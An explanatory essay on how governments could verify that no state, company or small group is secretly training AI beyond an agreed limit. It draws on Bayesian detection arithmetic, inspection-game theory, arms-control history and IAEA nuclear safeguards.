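# Confirming that no one is secretly developing dangerous AI

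## What must be confirmed, and why a hidden project matters

Many proposals for managing the risks of advanced AI include a limit on what anyone may build, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a halt to work on systems more capable than people. Governments have set similar limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors have spent decades learning how to check them. No binding international limit on AI exists yet. If governments agreed on one, they would need a way to tell whether a state, a company or a smaller group was secretly breaking it. A covert project is AI development that breaks an agreed or legal limit and that its owners deliberately hide from those who check compliance.

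What counts as a covert project depends on where the limit is set. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict one. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer), about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the rule applied only to clusters of thousands of chips, a private cluster of 100 would be legal, and inspectors would have no reason to look for it.

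### The acute risk period

The demand for confidence about secret work comes from a particular view of how the danger from AI might end. MIRI (2017), a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out this view by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. MIRI argued that humanity first needs a stable period in which to work out what it wants, and that this can't begin until the "acute risk period" ends. That is the period when some actor could cause an irreversible catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI put ending this period first because it expected people who rush irreversible decisions about the long-term future to make them catastrophically badly.

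MIRI expected a careful project, rather than inspectors, to end the period. The project would get ahead in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level ability across all kinds of thinking) and use limited, task-specific systems to develop some "risk-mitigating technology", which the post does not specify. Eight years later, Scher and colleagues at the same institute proposed instead that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, lasting decades if necessary, while researchers work out how to make superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) safe. Such a halt only holds off the danger, so any assurance about secret work has to last as long as the halt does.

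The philosopher Toby Ord's related idea of "existential security" covers every threat to humanity's long-term potential, not only AI. The essay *What is existential security* reproduces the main passages from his book *The Precipice*. Ord means a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low", since he thinks zero risk is impossible. At a steady risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would have only about 100 more centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 percent and shrank by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

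The same arithmetic applies, over a shorter period, to a search for covert projects. Suppose each year of a halt carried a 1 percent chance that a covert project caused a catastrophe before anyone found it. Over 30 years, the chance would be about 26 percent if the years were independent. A long halt may therefore need a much stronger search than a short one.

One project can undo everyone else's restraint because its harm can spread to others. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would threaten everyone. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The argument also applies to systems other than superintelligence. Baker,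 Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that tests its own systems carefully would still face terrorists helped by another state's careless system, and its caution would have weakened its own industry.

Suspicion can do some of the same damage as a hidden project, even if no such project exists. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Leaders who feared a hidden project might abandon the agreement and build the dangerous system themselves, so credible confirmation is useful even if nobody cheats. People who expect a hidden project to kill everybody will need stronger confirmation than those who expect it to bring its owner a military advantage.

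### Three claims that need different evidence

People who think a verification system could deal with secret AI development may be making any of three claims. The first is that no covert project exists. The second, which is weaker, is that no covert project could reach a dangerous level before others found and stopped it. The third is that defenses are good enough that a covert project would not matter. Discussions often shift between these claims, although they require very different things of a search.

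Scher and colleagues come closest to needing confirmation that no covert project exists. Assurance against secret projects is a key aim of their agreement, and they argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. Half a million hidden chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world owns ten million or a hundred million. They would therefore have governments track down chips already sold as well as monitor new ones leaving the factory. With a ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents, the search would have to cover a great many small sites. However, their agreement does not rely only on ruling out secret projects. It would let existing chips keep running under supervision and count on enforcement to stop a state that decided to use them openly for a forbidden project.

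Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies on the claim that a secret project could be found and stopped in time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that a cheating state would use the other 1.5 percent in the worst possible way, and calculates that the state would still need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, similarly report that about 99 percent of the relevant computing capacity sits in large data centers that owners could declare. Both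 figures describe the same plan, so neither independently confirms the other, and the estimate of more than a decade depends on a model of how much AI progress requires chips.

The claim can be put more exactly. Let *s* be the size of a covert project, *D(s)* the time it needs to reach a dangerous level, *F(s)* the time others need to find it, and *R* the time they need to stop it once found. The claim holds if

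*F(s) + R < D(s)*

for every size *s* that an actor could assemble in secret. A very large project would get to the danger quickly but would leave a lot to find. A very small one might never come to light, and this would do no harm so long as *D(s)* was longer than the agreement had to last. Searchers could then ignore everything below a certain size, which makes their task enormously easier. In exchange they have to trust an estimate of *D(s)*, and no inspection of buildings can supply that.

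*D(s)* also shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed to train an AI to a given level by a factor of three each year. If the trend held, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41 of the same chips in five years. Alexander accepts that this applies to Plan A. He writes that once the kind of hardware a university laboratory owns is enough to train a dangerous system, deals between parties who distrust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Because of this trend, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms as well as training.

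Baker and colleagues think the world will eventually have to rely on defenses, because chips keep getting better and more plentiful and verification probably cannot hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced work, so that governments can understand new capabilities and use them defensively before they spread. A search for hidden projects would then have to keep them behind the open frontier until defenses are in place. After that, the search could miss a covert project entirely without disaster, and most of the evidence would have to come from tests of the defenses themselves.

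Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favor the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. In computer security, defenders may eventually win, but systems able to attack could arrive before anyone has hardened the infrastructure. They call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, a judgment based on examples rather than measurement. The disagreement is partly about which threat the defenses must stop. Defenses built with the best open systems might well hold against a covert project that lags two years behind them, but there is little reason to expect them to hold against a superintelligence that nobody else has.

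### What a project needs, and who might run one

A project near the frontier needs chips, electricity, buildings, skilled people, money and algorithms. Baker and colleagues put the scale at thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They would build verification around compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI) because electricity has too many other uses and because algorithms and data take up hardly any space. AI chips are specialized and expensive, and few factories can make them. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would cost a little over $300 million, not including buildings or power lines.

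Trying to hide one input to an AI project can expose another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data center built underwater to avoid detection by satellites. The owner might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and the company's staff could talk. Even without such a data center, the workforce is large. The published lists of contributors include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini, and they probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. AI that automates research and engineering would reduce the number of people needed.

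Algorithms leave the least evidence, because a better training method is an idea that a few people can carry in their heads. Such a method can also change how much of everything else a project needs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That was roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A secret advance of the same size would make hidden chips far more dangerous without changing their number.

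The traces also depend on who runs the project. A state has the strongest means of hiding one, since it can classify records, silence staff and build on closed land. But its project would probably also be the largest, with more imports, more construction and a larger payroll, and foreign intelligence services already watch other states for such signs. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but that this might change as governments recognized the stakes.

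A company already owns chips and employs the right people, so it may not need a secret building. The easiest course is to run forbidden work in a known data center and describe it as something else. The evidence would then be in computer logs, power readings, cloud bills and the memories of employees, who can resign and talk. Investigators would also have to work out whether the company had acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, because a host government should notice a violation sooner than a foreign inspector would, and its failure to report one could point to complicity.

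A small group has few insiders and few records. It would have to rent computing time or buy chips through intermediaries, which would leave the kind of trail that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) traces using indictments and investigative reporting. The cost of frontier training is the main protection against such groups for now, but it may not last. MIRI acknowledged in 2017 that the first AGI might come from a small startup if building it turned out not to need much capital. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale computing out of their scheme, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computers. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

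### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. Suppose a company reports that it used its data center in March only to answer customers' questions. If it spent half the month training a forbidden model there, the declaration is incorrect. If the report is true but leaves out a second data center that the company owns, the declaration is correct but incomplete, and inspectors could study the first data center for years without learning about the second.

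The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, learned this difference when Iraq's secret program was discovered in 1991. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, by Laura Rockwood, a former head of the nonproliferation section of the agency's legal office, describes how the agency had until then concentrated in practice on declared material at declared facilities for about 20 years. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspections should cover both correctness and completeness, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). In a later report to the board, the IAEA (2013) described checking both as its right and its obligation.

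Some states objected that nobody can prove a negative. Hans Blix, the agency's director general in the 1990s, conceded that no system could give absolute assurance. Rockwood argues that inspectors can still look for indications of undeclared activity and gain confidence when a serious search finds none. Other critics were willing to let the agency follow up such indications but not search for them. Blix compared this to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

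Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to AI. Inspectors would check that declared computing work was what its owner said it was, and then that the models, data and code complied with the rules. To confirm that the declarations were complete, they would also check that declared data centers did no undeclared work, and that nobody had undeclared data centers or large scattered collections of chips. That last check covers racks concealed inside a known facility as well as separate sites. If all the checks succeed, no large-scale violation is possible. If one check is weak, a sensible cheat will exploit it, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest check. A cheat could also spread small violations over several checks, and Baker and colleagues would set the thresholds lower to allow for this.

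They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all of the checks:

- security features built into the chips, which would record what the chips do
- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use from outside the chips
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

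Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because they judge that each is too narrow or that a determined cheat could get around it.

The paper is a RAND working report that has not been formally peer reviewed, and it is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews rather than trials of a complete system. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until substantial further research is done. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are somewhat more hopeful and think that serious effort could make rules on data centers verifiable within a few years. Their example involves installing special hardware in data centers, so inspectors would need to know where the data centers are. The layers that depend on people could start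 sooner and could reach undeclared sites, but a small, loyal and closely watched team would be hard to expose through whistleblower programs, interviews or spying.

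## How a failed search can count as evidence

When a search for covert projects finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the searchers missed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the amount of confidence that an empty search should add. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that an actor has a covert project. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find the project if there were one. If the search never raises a false alarm, the chance that a project exists after the search has found nothing is

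*p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

Suppose the chance that an actor has a secret project (*p*) is 10 percent, and the chance that a search would find an existing project (*d*) is 80 percent. Out of 1,000 such actors, 100 would have a project, and the search would miss 20 of them. It would also find nothing at the 900 actors without one. That makes 920 actors where the search found nothing, 20 of whom have a project, so a failed search lowers the chance that an actor has one from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent.

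The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An official who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a rival was cheating would put it at about 17 percent after the same search. Two governments with different starting estimates can therefore accept everything in an inspection report and still disagree about whether it is safe to sign an agreement.

A single value for *d* also hides how detection varies with project size. Suppose the 10 percent is split evenly between large projects, which the search finds 95 percent of the time, and small ones, which it finds 20 percent of the time. An empty search then leaves about a 4.5 percent chance that a project exists, and if one does, there is about a 94 percent chance that it is small. How reassuring that is depends on how close a small project could get to dangerous AI.

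### When several methods fail together

Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent". If so, several weak methods together could do better than one good one. For example, if three methods each miss half of all covert projects and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same project only one time in eight. If all three find nothing, the 10 percent starting chance that a covert project exists falls to about 1.4 percent.

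Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something defeats all three methods at once, and that they otherwise work as before. The chance of missing a project rises from 12.5 percent to about 21 percent, which raises the final probability that a secret project exists to about 2.3 percent. Adding more methods with the same weakness wouldn't help much, since even a hundred could not bring that probability below about 1.1 percent.

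Some of the six layers can fail for the same reason. Network taps and power sensors both have to be installed, so neither can detect a data center that nobody knows about. Both would also probably send their data to small computing clusters that each side trusts, so a flaw in those clusters could compromise both layers. Whistleblower programs and interviews are both less effective against a small, loyal team. For an undeclared site, the six layers may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

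### Many actors and repeated searches

A worldwide limit holds only if every actor complies. Suppose ten actors each have the resources for a covert project, and searches have reduced the probability that any given actor has one to 2 percent. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one actor has a covert project is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Reducing that total to 2 percent would require reducing the probability for each actor to about 0.2 percent. If the probability for each was 10 percent before the search, searchers would need about a 98 percent chance of detecting a covert project in every actor that had one.

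If the actors would all cheat for the same reason, such as suspicion of one another, the chance that at least one has a project is below 18 percent, but finding one would strongly suggest there are more. The calculation also assumes that all ten are equally suspect, which is unlikely. Still, it shows why falling costs make a search harder in two ways, because each project gets smaller and harder to find, and more actors can afford one.

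Repeating the search every year adds less evidence than one might expect. A search that missed a site last year probably missed it for a reason, such as a wrong idea of what the site would look like, and that reason will usually still be there this year. Treating the annual searches as independent therefore gives too much weight to repeated failures. If each had an 80 percent chance of finding an existing site, five empty years would cut the 10 percent probability that there is one to an implausible 0.004 percent or less.

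Suppose that the search cannot detect 15 percent of possible projects, and that each year it finds 94 percent of the rest. It still has an 80 percent chance of detecting a project that exists in the first year. But a second year of finding nothing lowers the chance that there is a secret project only from 2.2 percent to about 1.7 percent, and more years of the same search cannot lower it below 1.6 percent. Searchers would learn more by changing their method. They also need to keep looking, because someone could start a new project after they stop.

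### False alarms and late discoveries

Real searches also produce false alarms. Suppose the search wrongly signals a violation for 5 percent of actors who have no project. If the starting chance of a project was 10 percent, an empty result now leaves a 2.3 percent chance instead of 2.2. The error rate has a much larger effect on how to interpret an alarm. An alarm raises a 10 percent starting chance to 64 percent, but raises a 1 percent starting chance to only 14 percent. Ten innocent actors, each searched once a year for ten years, would set off about five false alarms in total.

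Searchers can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they act, but they will then miss more real projects. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that both inspectors and inspected parties want to avoid false alarms, and that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) adds that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, since a state might comply and be punished anyway. A false alarm can even lead to war, as it did in 2003, when Iraq was invaded over weapons programs it had already suspended.

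A search can also find a violation too late. According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), the rates of false alarms and missed violations are enough to judge an inspection plan if the players do not care about time. In a search for dangerous AI, time matters very much, because detection must come early enough for others to act before the harm is done.

Suppose a search finds 80 percent of projects within a year, with an undiscovered project equally likely to be found in any month, and others need six months to stop a project after it is found. If the project needs two years to become dangerous, the searchers have 18 months to find it and succeed about 91 percent of the time. If it needs only one year, they have six months and succeed about 55 percent of the time. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that a system that finds a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained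 and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He would check runs while they are under way and have a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious ones.

### A hider who adapts to the search

All of these calculations treat a covert project like a lost object, which stays where it is. But people hiding a project can study the search and plan around it. Game theorists have studied this problem, which they call an inspection game, since the arms control studies of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents such games as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party can manipulate the data and the inspector must use limited resources strategically.

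Suppose inspectors can visit only one of two sites, an ordinary industrial site or a crowded military base. A visit would expose a project at the industrial site 90 percent of the time, but one at the base only 30 percent of the time. If inspectors always visit the industrial site, the hider will use the base and they will find nothing. Their best plan is to choose at random, going to the base three times out of four. The hider then faces a 22.5 percent chance of discovery at either place. An official who advertised the inspections as 90 percent effective would be assuming that the hider had not considered them when choosing a site.

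Adaptation can also help the inspectors, because the prospect of being caught may persuade an actor not to start. If cheating brings a gain *G* when undetected and a loss *L* when detected, an actor who weighs the two stays honest as long as the chance of detection, *d*, is greater than *G/(G + L)*. That threshold is 20 percent if the loss is four times the gain, and 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss. Few penalties would deter an actor who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, while a leader who expects it to kill everyone might not need deterring.

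Deterrence lowers *p*, but how much an empty search reassures us also depends on who is deterred. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actors would start a project without inspections, and inspections deter half of them. If inspections deter easy-to-detect and hard-to-detect actors equally, an empty search leaves about a 1 percent chance of a hidden project. If they deter only actors whom the search would have caught, the same 20 undetected projects remain, and an empty search leaves about a 2.1 percent chance. Inspections reduce the number of projects in both cases, but in the second an empty search is hardly more reassuring than it would be without deterrence.

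Avenhaus and his coauthors also show that leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it, fits naturally into the theory of inspection games. Without that commitment, an inspectorate that finds everyone complying may decide its visits are a waste of money and cut them back, which makes cheating attractive again. A binding promise to inspect at a known rate, without revealing where, prevents this.

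### The secrets that inspections expose

States that want an arms agreement rarely give inspectors more access, even if that would improve detection. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because the access needed to confirm compliance also exposes military secrets. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

They set this out in a model of bargaining between a state that might arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to discourage secret arming. In slightly simplified notation, this requires

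*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k*

Here *S* is the total value that the agreement creates for both sides, which is also the most the potential cheat can lose if caught. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be after arming successfully than after being caught and punished, *k* is the cost of trying, and *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period. *τ* is the chance that the monitoring state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *δ* discounts the future. If *λ* is 10 percent, *S* is 4 and *G* is 10, then, ignoring *k* and the discount, *τ* must be at least 17 percent. If *G* doubles, *τ* must be at least 44 percent.

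The model also has an upper limit on access, beyond which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if assurance requires less openness than this limit. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections exposed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

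The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this account well. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work, and the great powers agreed on limits without inspections. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors, and the powers did not agree on any. Britain had particular reason to refuse inspectors, because its military stocks had run dangerously low and it did not want France to see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

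In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty used a narrower method. A sensor at a missile factory could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. American officials signed the treaty understanding that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

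Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, along with Iraq, because they differ widely, and the arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure does not measure how many agreements failed because of the conflict between transparency and security. But the archives show that officials on several sides worried about this conflict and turned down inspections because of it, which is good evidence that it would come up in negotiations over AI.

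One way around the problem is to send inspectors from a neutral body who report only whether a state is complying. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, compared past treaties and found institutional inspectors in 47 percent of agreements among many states but only 5 percent of those between two. But both sides have to believe that the body will report what it finds and that the other side has no spies in it. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq.

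### Where AI falls

The conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical features, on whether the two are developed and deployed differently, and on how quickly one can be turned into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Poor distinguishability means inspectors need to see more, and high integration means they learn more secrets while looking.

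Vaynman and Volpe applied the two variables to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

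They call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They also put AI there, because military AI will probably look the same as civilian AI until somebody examines its inner workings, and AI is coming to be used in almost everything.

That judgment is a forecast in their conclusion about algorithms and military applications. AI was not one of the 24 technologies, and their rules for the data set excluded components such as microprocessors. A large cluster of AI chips is a different kind of object, which Daley places between ballistic missiles and biotechnology. It needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power, and cooling and networking equipment, so it is fairly easy to recognize. Working out what it is computing is much harder, and the same machines may serve customers,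 researchers and intelligence agencies. AI clusters score high on integration by any measure.

The wording of a rule can change how easy it is to tell a violation from permitted activity. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motorized vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would no longer have had to tell the two apart, though the economic cost might have been intolerable. Requiring every large cluster to be declared works the same way and costs far less. Any undeclared large cluster breaks the rule, whatever it is running, so searchers only have to show that it exists. At declared clusters, inspectors still have to find out what the machines are doing.

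Military and civilian technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart without any deliberate rule. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in limiting missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in hardened silos, while its civilian rockets grew larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the chances of detecting a covert AI project will depend on how companies build ordinary data centers as well as on sensor quality.

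For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behavior instead of capabilities, and they accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterward may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it is no use against an irreversible catastrophe.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a nuclear test ban from the late 1950s until 1963, and their talks show how hard it can be to agree on what a search needs. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20, then withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies".

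The Americans kept lowering the number of inspection visits they proposed. Kennedy wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that the number had dropped from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, and admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections were so difficult for the Soviet Union. By February 1963 the American figure was seven, while Moscow would consider two or three. A press report that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a compromise that reporters believed would allow 30 visits over seven years, slightly more than four a year.

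Neither three nor seven was based on a calculation. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many visits it needed. Suppose instruments recorded 70 ambiguous events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would give a 4 percent chance of catching a single secret test, and seven would give 10 percent. If there were five secret tests that year, the chances of catching at least one would be 20 and 42 percent. Whether any of these chances is enough depends on what the cheat stands to gain and how much risk the other side will accept.

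The diplomatic history association ADST (2016) recounts that Western governments also feared setting a precedent with an agreement that nobody could check. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspections, and negotiators signed it within weeks.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, uses this episode to argue that better monitoring can make agreement harder. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. The records that confirm compliance could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are and how quickly it could mobilize them. AI makes such inferences easier, and a government has to consider what a rival might learn from stored records with the tools available in ten years. It therefore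 hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access.

The last part of his argument draws on a history of nuclear verification by Nancy Gallagher, who found that political actors decide how much verification is adequate. Opponents of the test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was true, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Coe and Vaynman think such political disputes arise mostly because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy hawks at home would expose too much. If they are right, a way of checking that revealed less would also calm the disputes, but if Gallagher is right, opponents would find another defect.

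Baker and colleagues propose addressing the spying problem with equipment designed to check how chips are used without exposing models, data or code. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman described the general aim as "demonstrable control" over information, meaning that the inspected state can limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit holds. Nuclear disarmament researchers have pursued the same aim with zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects match without revealing their properties.

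Daley argues that better monitoring can backfire, but he supports this with reasoning, not measurements. It does not always backfire, since the missile factory sensor helped make a treaty possible by taking a narrower measurement. Better analysis reduces both the access that inspectors need and the access that a government can safely give. It makes an agreement harder only if the second reduction is larger, and nobody has measured either for AI. Daley reports that recent work has reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven against a determined state, much as Baker and colleagues regard their own technical layers.

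In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for the technology. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the two governments would accept a large loss of secrets in return for assurance now. This would make sense to governments that feared AI itself more than they feared each other.

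Audits and privacy-preserving equipment work at sites that inspectors already know about. An undeclared site has no such equipment to limit what inspectors learn. If they suspect a building on a military base, someone has to go inside and will see whatever else is there. States can avoid this problem by gathering evidence from outside, without permission. This is why so many Cold War agreements covered only what satellites could see.

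## Secret nuclear programs and how they came to light

Most knowledge about searching for hidden weapons work comes from nuclear programs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it, a system called safeguards. Several states ran secret programs anyway, and the agency rebuilt much of its system after learning how it had missed one of them.

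### Counting nuclear material

Inspectors concentrate on plutonium and highly enriched uranium because a nuclear bomb needs one or the other. Both are hard to make. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it out. Each facility's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare those accounts with what they count, weigh and sample.

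At the end of an accounting period they calculate

*MUF = B + I − O − E*

Here *B* is the stock at the beginning, *I* is what came in, *O* is what went out, and *E* is the stock that inspectors find at the end. *MUF* stands for "material unaccounted for". It should be zero in a store of sealed containers, but it almost never is in a plant that processes powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the pipes.

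Inspectors therefore need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for some manufacturing waste, but not much, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

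The significant quantity determines how many items inspectors have to check. Suppose a store holds 300 containers and a thief would have to empty ten of them to get one significant quantity. Inspectors who open 62 at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty container. If two containers held enough for a bomb, inspectors would have to open about 205 for the same chance.

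Accounting is much weaker at plants that handle material in bulk. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the error in its annual balance has a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 80 kg. If the agency tolerates a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, accounting alone has a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reaches about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Monthly balances with the same percentage error would lower this threshold to about 22 kg for a sudden theft, but small thefts spread over the year would still be hard to detect.

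Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera above a pool of used reactor fuel shows whether anyone has moved the fuel. Neither stops a theft, but if nobody has touched a container, it still holds what it held last time, and inspectors needn't measure it again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the agency ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states.

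Inspectors also have to find a theft in time. They plan their visits around the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and finished every other part of the weapon:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
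|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

The agency's traditional goal was to detect a theft within about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A well-prepared state that stole metal just after an inspection could therefore finish a weapon's metal parts before the next inspection. Even where the agency meets its goal, other governments may have little time to respond.

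*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA can accept longer detection times where it is confident that a state has no secret facilities. Anyone who stole nuclear material there would first have to build a plant to process it, so inspectors can watch the declared sites less closely.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT at the start and accepted inspections. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a large nuclear complex near Baghdad, about twice a year during the 1980s to check the research reactors' fuel, and they found it where Iraq said it was. They did not routinely ask what went on in the other buildings. Several thousand people were working on a bomb elsewhere in the complex and at sites that Iraq had never declared.

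Iraq's main enrichment method used huge electromagnets to separate the two kinds of uranium. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so Western analysts had little reason to expect it. They were watching for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most modern programs use.

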